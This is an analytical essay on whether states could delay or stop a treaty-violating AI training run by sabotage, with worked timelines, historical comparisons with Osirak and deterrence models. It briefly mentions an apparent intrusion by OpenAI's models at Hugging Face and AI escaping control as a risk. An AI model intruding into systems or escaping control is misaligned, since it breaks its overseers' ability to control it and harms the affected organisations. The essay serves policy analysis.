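Sabotage delays a run if training halts and then resumes at its old speed. The run finishes later by the length of the halt plus the time spent repeating lost work, regardless of how much training was left.

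Sabotage slows a run if training continues at reduced speed. At half speed, the rest of the run takes twice as long, so the same damage adds more time early in a run than late. Hidden corruption that makes each day of training less useful also slows a run if the developer trains longer to compensate.

Sabotage stops a run if the violator never reaches the result. This happens when the violator loses every usable checkpoint and the means to start again, including accelerators, power, training data, code and staff, or when its government decides to give up. Losing only the checkpoints delays the run, because a developer with a working cluster can begin again.

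Knowledge is especially hard to destroy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, also Chinese. The rest went on other work, including experiments to find out which methods work at scale. A violator that lost its cluster would still know the results, so a second attempt should cost much less than the first.

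### How long training runs last

Epoch AI lists the length of many training runs. Six of the largest language models on its list took between 89 and 104 days.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 92 days |
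| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 days |

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because algorithms and chips improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. If the trend continues, runs would reach that limit in about 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. However, the six runs above show no growth after 2023. Much of the increase came earlier, since GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020. A hundred days is therefore a reasonable assumption for a large run, but the list has no frontier model from 2026.

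The main run is also only part of training a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training, the further training that follows the main run. A violator might need weeks of post-training before its model became dangerous, which would give an attacker more time. According to Epoch AI, the gap between the end of training and a public announcement is often weeks or months, but that includes product testing and launch preparations that a secret project could skip.

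### One case, four attacks

In an illustrative case, a prohibited run needs 100 days and a rival detects it on day 40. The rival's leaders take 14 days to weigh the evidence, call on the violator to comply and order an attack. The earliest strike is therefore on day 54, with 46 days of training left. This is less favourable to the attacker than the earlier example of a 120-day run, in which 80 days remained.

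| Attack | Date of strike | Run ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access ready, one 5-day outage | Day 54 | About day 105 | Delayed by 5 days |
| No access, 270-day lead time | Day 324 | Day 100 | No effect |
| Half the cluster destroyed and not replaced | Day 54 | Day 146 | Slowed, finishing 46 days late |
| A 5-day outage at once and after every 20 days of work | Days 54, 79 and 104 | About day 115 | Delayed by 15 days |

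A five-day outage would be severe by ordinary standards. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that one pre-training run on about 8,000 accelerators lost a total of 51 hours to faults, repeated work and slowdowns. The power cuts that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine lasted less than a day. Even so, a five-day outage would lengthen the prohibited run by only 5 per cent.

Without access, the attack comes 224 days after the run has ended. Even if the attacker began preparing on the day of detection, before its leaders had decided anything, the attack would still not come until day 310. A 270-day lead time is within the range of documented operations, several of which took much longer. For the attack to land before day 100, the attacker would need to finish preparing within 46 days of the decision.

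Destroying half the cluster would delay the run far more than the outage, because the remaining 46 days of work would take 92. Permanently disabling a tenth of the accelerators would delay it about as much as the outage, pushing its end to about day 105. Damage on either scale is hard to cause by hacking and probably counts as a use of force.

The attacker can cause repeated outages only by getting back in each time. The third strike comes on day 104, after the run should have finished. If the attacker could cause a five-day outage after every day of work, the run would last until day 330, but that would take 46 successful attacks.

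### Earlier detection and shorter runs

Changing the detection date or the length of the run affects the four attacks very differently.

| Run and detection | Strike if access is ready | One outage | Half the cluster destroyed | Repeated outages | Strike with a 270-day lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days, detected on day 40 | Day 54 | Day 105 | Day 146 | Day 115 | Day 324 |
| 100 days, detected on day 10 | Day 24 | Day 105 | Day 176 | Day 120 | Day 294 |
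| 21 days, detected on day 5 | Day 19 | Day 26 | Day 23 | Day 26 | Day 289 |
| 270 days, detected on day 40 | Day 54 | Day 275 | Day 486 | Day 325 | Day 324 |

The three middle columns give the day the run ends. Detecting the breach a month earlier lengthens the delay from destroying half the cluster, but not the delay from a single outage. It also gives sanctions or talks another month to work before the original finishing date.

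The 270-day run is about as long as Epoch AI thinks worthwhile. Even so, an attacker who started with no access and needed 270 days to prepare would strike 54 days after the run ended. A state that could prepare an attack in three months, as Sandworm may have done against Ukraine's substations in 2022, would be ready well before the end.

Short runs are the hardest case for sabotage, and they are realistic. Microsoft AI reports that its run spent 90 per cent of its time on useful training, so the 51 hours it lost imply a total of about 510 hours, or 21 days. The model uses about 35 billion of its trillion weights on each token (a short piece of text), and it learned from 30 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight used per token, so the run took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At the same speed,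 the cluster would pass that limit in less than four days.

No government could detect such a breach, deliberate for two weeks and then strike in time. The draft's low limit makes a timely strike even harder, because a violator can finish a prohibited run sooner. For runs this short, enforcement has to rely on controlling large clusters before training begins.

### Spare clusters

A violator with other accelerators could undo much of the damage. In the worked case, suppose it replaces the destroyed half of its cluster after ten days. In those ten days it completes five days' worth of work, then needs another 41 days at full speed and finishes on day 105. Destroying half the cluster would then delay the run no more than a five-day outage would.

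The figures from Denain and Wu suggest that a large developer has other computing power to draw on, since final runs take so little of its research budget. Those figures cover a year of spending, though, and a final run may occupy most of the company's best cluster while it lasts. The research chips could also be the wrong type or too scattered to help. But some developers can spread a run over several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

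An agreement that kept the violator's other accelerators under monitoring would make this recovery harder, or at least easier to see.

### When the developer distrusts its checkpoints

The violator's own caution could delay the run more than the outage does. In the worked case, a developer that discarded three weeks of checkpoints would resume on day 59 with 33 days of work done and finish on day 126. If it trusted none of its checkpoints and started over, it would finish on day 159.

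Developers have ways to avoid throwing so much away. Microsoft AI designed its training so that two runs with the same hardware, settings and software produce bit-for-bit identical models. After a restart, its engineers compare the repeated steps with the earlier records. A developer working this way could rerun short stretches from before the attack and check whether the results match its saved checkpoints. Rechecking all three weeks would take as long as repeating the work, but the developer could check a sample, or use a second cluster while the main run continued. These checks would miss tampered code or data, which would give the same wrong result each time.

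A company that doubts its own systems may also choose to keep them off. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks after its models' intrusion at Hugging Face. When OpenAI announced this, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, though smaller ones continued. In the worked case, a two-week shutdown would move the end of the run to day 114. But OpenAI chose to pause while under public scrutiny, and a government racing to finish a prohibited model might restart as soon as it could.

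### Why stopping a run is so hard

MIRI, which also produced the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than prevent it, partly because developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Malware would probably not destroy all the hardware, because operators who spotted the attack could switch off the power. It would also be hard to hit every site with conventional weapons.

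The essay's evidence from tabletop exercises also suggests that sabotage slows AI development without stopping it. In the games its author had seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept advancing at a reduced pace. None of the espionage, hacking or even missile strikes halted development. The author admits the sample is limited, and the results depend on what the games' designers assumed about sabotage. The argument about checkpoints is stronger because it rests on how developers already work.

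Even if a violator loses all its saved work, a surviving cluster can finish a new run 100 days after it restarts. To stop the run by force, the attacker would have to destroy every copy of the checkpoints and every cluster that could train the model, then keep the violator from buying more chips. An attack on that scale would be closer to a war on the country's AI industry than to a quick response to one breach.

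A political decision can stop a run without sabotage. The violator's government might switch off the cluster because sanctions were about to begin, because a company had been training without the government's knowledge, or because it preferred the agreement to a race. Sabotage could contribute to that decision, but it could also make the government more determined to continue.

### What happened after Osirak

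Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the best-known case of an attack meant to gain time. Eight aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating, and France never rebuilt it. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

Historians dispute whether Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it did not do so substantially. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to divert plutonium. France could then have cut off the fuel.

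Iraq's weapons effort grew after the raid on Osirak. According to figures Reiter cites, it went from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein also freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, imprisoned since 1979, and put him to work on a bomb. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, but the new programme continued in secret.

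Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the 1981 raid on Osirak forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route but also set off a new, secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. The New Statesman quotes her as dating the new programme to September 1981, three months after the raid. Reiter has Saddam ordering his scientists to build a weapon as early as December 1979, but both agree that the raid increased Iraq's determination.

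Defenders of Israel's raid on Iraq point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended its nuclear programme. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, says that Israel's attacks on Iraq and later Syria significantly postponed both countries' programmes. Even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025), which is critical of Israeli policy, accepts that the attacks set back young programmes. Reiter answers that Iraq had not worked out how to design a weapon by 1991, so it would probably have had no bomb even without the raid.

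Both sides may be partly right, because Israel permanently stopped one reactor but not Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. A state that halts a prohibited training run faces the same risk, since the violator could abandon the damaged cluster, build a larger one in secret and bar inspectors from both.

How far the comparison applies depends on the violator's position. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with little nuclear infrastructure may give up after an attack, while one that has mastered the technology may speed up. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, based on very few cases. A state that can train a frontier model is clearly in the more advanced group. But Iraq had ten years to expand its effort, whereas an AI violator might finish its first run within weeks of the attack and have little need for a second.

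### What could a few weeks be used for?

Braut-Hegghammer's question about bombing Iran, "time to do what?", applies equally to sabotaging an AI training run. In an opinion piece carried by iranian.com, she says the options after an attack are more strikes, containment or regime change. In Iraq between 1991 and 2003, she writes, further strikes achieved little, containment crumbled and regime change was a disaster. Against a nuclear-armed state, regime change is hardly an option.

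The most obvious use of sabotage is to give another measure time to take effect. In the worked case, one outage helps only if that measure needs between 46 and 51 days from the strike. Three outages raise the upper limit to 61 days, and destroying half the cluster raises it to 92. A government that needed 60 days to revive its own AI programme would gain nothing from one outage, while three would give it just enough time.

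Suspending the treaty could take longer than most of these delays would last. The Vienna Convention's three-month period would end around day 130 if the injured state gave notice on day 40. Only the destruction of half the cluster would delay the run that long.

A delay of a few weeks would rarely be enough for the injured state to catch up. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four. A five-day delay is about 2 per cent of the average gap, and a 46-day delay is about a fifth. The injured state could use the time to repair software flaws or move sensitive systems offline before the new model was ready, but it could do most of that without sabotage.

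A short delay would be most valuable as a chance to get the violator to extend it. Talks during a five-day outage could persuade its government to keep the cluster off, and the run paused, while inspectors examined it. The attacker would have to offer something in return, such as lifting sanctions or opening its own data centres to inspection. Braut-Hegghammer similarly argues that strikes may be counterproductive in the long term unless the attacker also addresses the target's security concerns.

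## Would the threat deter a violation even if an attack might fail?

A threat of sabotage that might fail could still deter a cautious government. It probably wouldn't deter one that thinks the prohibited model would decide its survival, because losing a few days or weeks would matter little compared with what it hoped to gain. The threat would be much stronger if a violator also expected sanctions, or expected its rival to abandon the agreement and start training too.

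### Denial and punishment

A threat can deter by denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail, or by punishment, which would leave the violator worse off even if the act succeeded. MIRI's example of denial is arming an ally so that it can resist an attack, and its example of punishment is threatening sanctions over an invasion.

A rough calculation shows why an attack that only delays a training run is weak denial. Let V be the value of the prohibited model to the violator if it arrives on time, p the chance that an attack takes effect before the run ends, and f the share of the value that the attack destroys. Let K be the cost of any punishment, and suppose for simplicity that punishment follows whenever the attack does. On average, cheating is then worth

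V × (1 − p × f) − p × K.

As an invented example, suppose V is 100, p is 0.6 and keeping the agreement is worth 50. If the attack would end the project for good, f is 1 and cheating is worth only 40 even without punishment, so the state complies. If the attack would only delay the model and reduce its value by a tenth, cheating would be worth 94 without punishment. The violator's loss from punishment would then have to be more than 73 to make complying the better choice.

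How much a delay hurts the violator depends on why it wants the model. A company that wants a better product to sell loses little by finishing five days late, but a state trying to overtake its rival may lose nearly everything it hoped to gain if the delay gives the rival time to revive its own programme.

MIRI concludes that attacks on AI projects alone would impose too little cost, so MAIM would have to rely on threats against other assets. Deterrence by punishment is usually less stable than deterrence by denial and more likely to escalate. Broader hostilities, the top rung of MAIM's escalation ladder, could therefore do the most to deter a determined state, but the leaders making that threat would be most reluctant to carry it out.

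### Is being attacked any worse than stopping?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, object that a state that obeys the threat gives up its AI project, which is about what it would lose if it defied the threat and the attack succeeded. Since the attack may also fail, defiance looks like the better choice. If they are right, the value of complying in the calculation above is close to zero, and cheating is the better choice even if the attack would end the project.

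Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If rivals tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a racing state may choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money and talent on protecting its project instead of research. If it protected the project heavily while refusing inspections and talks, other governments would learn more about its intentions.

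These benefits would matter in a race, but they don't answer the objection about deterrence. A state enforcing a training limit needs to keep its rival from starting the run, and a rival that trains more slowly or more safely is still in breach. Hendrycks and Khoja add that no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the full response they describe. That is an untested forecast of how much risk leaders would accept.

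An agreement weakens the RAND objection more than their reply does. A state that complies gives up its prohibited project, but its rival does the same. If the state cheats and the rival finds out, it may temporarily lose its own training run and also lose the rival's restraint. It therefore has a reason to comply, provided it believes the rival would resume training. Gan's model suggests it may not believe this if both governments think a race would probably end in catastrophe.

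### What nuclear deterrence has that sabotage lacks

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD reliable and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. The table compares their objections with the answers in Hendrycks and Khoja's essay.

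| What makes MAD work | Objection to MAIM | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | AI progress is gradual | A recursion is a usable line, and ambiguity can also deter |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Projects may be hidden, and their danger is hard to judge | Inspections and other transparency measures can help |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace | MAIM doesn't need attribution |
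| Weapons for retaliation survive the first strike | The means to strike back may not survive | MAIM doesn't need retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, or the project may move elsewhere | AI projects are currently vulnerable to states |
| Weapons don't launch themselves | Advanced AI may escape control | This is another reason to deter a recursion |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments yet think this way | Security analysts see the stakes, and norms will change |

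Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not rely on retaliation. Under MAD, a state strikes back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it sabotages a rival's project before the project succeeds. But this means MAIM depends on the sabotage working, which is the part with the weakest evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution is only partly convincing. A developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, so anonymous attacks might discourage it from starting a run. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early attacks to show a rival their growing concern, and the rival can't understand that message if it doesn't know who attacked.

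The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why retaliation matters so much. In its nuclear version, a state considers striking first to destroy its enemy's weapons. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys them before the enemy can respond, D the damage from retaliation, and I the fixed cost of acting. Striking first pays only if the prize is larger than

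(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If I is 10, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the prize must exceed 120. If the enemy protects its weapons well enough to reduce π to 0.1, the prize must exceed 1,000. Reliable retaliation therefore makes waiting much more attractive than attacking.

In the version about an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate. The winner either dominates it completely or loses control of the AI, in which case both states suffer. Waiting is therefore unsafe, so the logic that held back the nuclear powers no longer applies. Punishment also deters less, because a state that expects to dominate its rivals has little reason to fear their later sanctions.

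Wildeford and Delaney question that assumption. The gap between the leading states might stay small, the trailing state might steal the model, and the trailing state's nuclear forces might survive whatever the leader's AI could do. The assumption is also much less plausible for a run that barely exceeds a treaty limit. If the finished model gave the violator only a modest advantage, other states could still punish that state after the run, even if their sabotage had come too late.

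### Would the attacker dare?

The violator also has to believe that the other government would carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the violator's own threats might deter that government from attacking. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project might decide that an American lead was less dangerous than the risk of such retaliation.

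Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to defend ambiguous red lines. They note that American generals have never said exactly which cyber attack would bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. That is weak evidence that the ambiguity worked, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. But if it did work, it should also make Beijing hesitate before attacking American data centres. An attacker could reduce the risk of retaliation by causing a brief outage instead of lasting damage, though that would frighten the violator less.

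Another difficulty is that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. An agreement could change them sooner, because the parties would already have accepted that a run above the limit was wrong.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a RAND objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against using sabotage to hold back a whole national industry. It matters less when the target is one prohibited run, unless the violator can quickly move that run to any of the other sites.

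### Red lines that rivals cannot see

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, gives an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated, as an example of a red line. MIRI considers that line too late. Ordinary AI-assisted programming turns into fully automated AI research by small steps, and a state could take each one without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing".

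An earlier line based on dangerous abilities would have other problems. Developers themselves can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after the main training run. Models that are better at general programming are probably better at AI research too, so a line based on research ability might cover much of the commercial industry. Foreign governments would have to judge all this from the outside.

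MIRI also argues that it is circular for Hendrycks and colleagues to propose using the threat of sabotage to press for inspections. Without inspections, a state may not know when its rival has crossed the line, so the rival has less reason to take the threat seriously.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would be slow enough to notice, and that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. Laws often forbid conduct that isn't "reasonable" without defining the word, and people still adjust their behaviour. Governments could begin with vague limits and clarify them in talks.

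Ambiguity about where the line is can help with deterrence, because a cautious state may stay well away from it. It helps less with enforcing an agreement, because the injured state has to show that a breach occurred before it can justify a countermeasure.

Jason Ross Arnold goes further in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), in a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits. He gives four reasons why rivals may misjudge each other:

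- Counting chips and data centres misses progress in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may contribute to the work.
- Spying can itself provoke a rival, as in Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma.

A government could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Arnold gives the example of a country that buys large numbers of chips for a national cloud computing service, and its rival mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. Each side might also strike first because it expects the other to do so.

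False alarms cause unnecessary attacks and also weaken deterrence. If a state expects to be sabotaged and punished even when it complies, it has less reason to comply. In the calculation above, suppose the rival would wrongly attack and punish a compliant state 20 per cent of the time. The value of complying then falls from 50 to 50 − 0.2K, and the punishment needed to deter cheating rises from 73 to 110, more than the prohibited model is worth.

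Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that rivals would spy on each other anyway, but a standing threat to attack makes mistakes more dangerous. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

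### Should states leave data centres open to attack?

MAIM works only if rivals can still sabotage each other's AI projects, so its supporters do not want states to make their data centres too hard to attack. Barnett and Scher compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against nuclear missiles. A side that could stop the other's missiles might have attacked without fear of retaliation, so staying vulnerable made a first strike less attractive to both.

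Hendrycks and Khoja would regard a state that hardened its AI projects while refusing negotiations as hostile. But a developer also has ordinary reasons to improve its security, because criminals, terrorists and foreign spies may want its model. Unlike an undefended city in the Cold War, which was exposed to a few nuclear-armed governments, a poorly defended computer network is exposed to anyone who can hack.

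According to Barnett and Scher, mutual vulnerability would require security strong enough to keep out everyone except states, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the project. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The gap in hacking ability between criminals and states may shrink as AI gives criminals better tools.

Even this compromise would leave the model exposed to theft by the rival state. A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article called such theft a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. That may be true in a race, but under an agreement, theft would leave two states with the prohibited model instead of one.

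American security policy is moving towards stronger protection of AI data centres. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, calls on Congress to update data centre security for AI, including protection against physical attacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for protecting finished models, in the data centres that run them, against the most advanced states. It would divide the network into strictly separated parts and use devices that let data travel in only one direction. Similar barriers around a training cluster would also obstruct a saboteur.

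Wildeford and Delaney describe, without fully endorsing, a strategy opposite to mutual vulnerability, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Because the strategy would keep an American victory possible, China would have a strong reason to attack before the defences were complete.

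Mazarr's more conciliatory version, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes while protecting, dispersing and concealing their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that Washington make its AI industry resilient, and does not propose restricting the pace of AI progress. Neither plan would suit a training limit without changes. A promise never to attack would need an exception for breaches, and hidden, scattered data centres would be very hard to inspect.

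Hardening could also make the remaining threats more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect major AI projects to become harder to hack. If cyber attack and covert sabotage stopped working, a government that still wanted to deter its rival would have only missiles left. It might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed the rival was training an advanced model there.

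An agreement could reduce this conflict by replacing the saboteur's hidden access with access that both sides know about. Developers could admit inspectors while securing their networks against everyone else. Barnett and Scher ask what the acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" might be. Jointly held keys, like those Finke describes, are one possible answer, because they would let a treaty partner stop a run without leaving the network open to hackers.

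### Tabletop exercises and formal models

In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on *AI 2027*, players who were sabotaged continued more slowly, so the fear of further attacks was not enough to stop them. This is only weak evidence of how a state would behave under an agreement, because the sample is small and the games were about a race.

Another strategy game, in which teams play governments such as the United States and China, has had more violent results. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams who thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leading team from deploying a transformative AI. The game's developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time. But players don't risk their careers or cities, so they may be quicker to attack than real leaders.

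The formal models are not much more encouraging. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of striking first makes the competition worse. Root suggests that shared dangers, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control, could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

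Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how a change in payoffs can make a state better off not racing if its rival doesn't race. In their first game, each state gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. When they account for the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation, each state gets 5 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 3, and its rival still gets nothing.

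In the second game, a state does best by holding back if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. With these numbers, that chance must be above one in three. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold has no practical significance. But the existence of a threshold shows how inspections could help a government that would prefer to comply, by giving it better evidence that its rival was complying. The threat of sabotage could also help if it made cheating less attractive, though false alarms would have the opposite effect.

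None of this research directly tests whether a threat of cyber sabotage would deter a state from violating an AI agreement. An exercise could test this by letting some teams secretly train above a limit, giving their rivals imperfect inspections and unreliable sabotage, and varying the punishment. Running the same exercise without the threat would show how many teams would have complied anyway.

### What inspections and clear limits change

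MIRI bases its criticism of MAIM on seven conditions for deterrence. The table compares how well the threat of sabotage meets them in an open race and under an agreement with inspections and a limit on training runs.

| Condition for deterrence | Open race | Agreement with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act requires crossing the red line | Doubtful, because progress is gradual | Mostly met while dangerous models need large runs |
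| The deterring state can monitor the line | Poorly met | Met at declared sites, doubtful at secret ones |
| The deterring state can state the line clearly | Partly met | Met, since the limit is a number |
| The threatened attack is within its power | Uncertain | Still uncertain |
| It would be willing to attack | Doubtful | More plausible after a proven breach |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful if the prize is dominance | More plausible, because a violator also loses its rival's restraint |
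| The violator weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain in a crisis | Still uncertain, though less pressure to race would help |

An agreement helps deterrence most by making the red line clearer. It also makes the threat more believable, because a government can defend a response to a measured violation more easily than an attack based on a guess about a rival's ambitions. But an agreement doesn't give hackers access to a secret cluster or make a five-day outage last longer.

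The limit would also need revision. Better algorithms keep shrinking the cluster needed to train a dangerous model, so a fixed limit on computation would eventually allow runs as dangerous as those it once prohibited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence can slow progress but probably not halt it permanently.

MIRI would move the red line to a much earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Both usually take longer than a training run and are easier to see, so other states would have more time to protest, impose sanctions or prepare an attack. The earlier line would also slow progress on beneficial AI. A state that already had a large cluster would be past this line when the agreement began, unless the treaty required it to dismantle the cluster or place it under monitoring.
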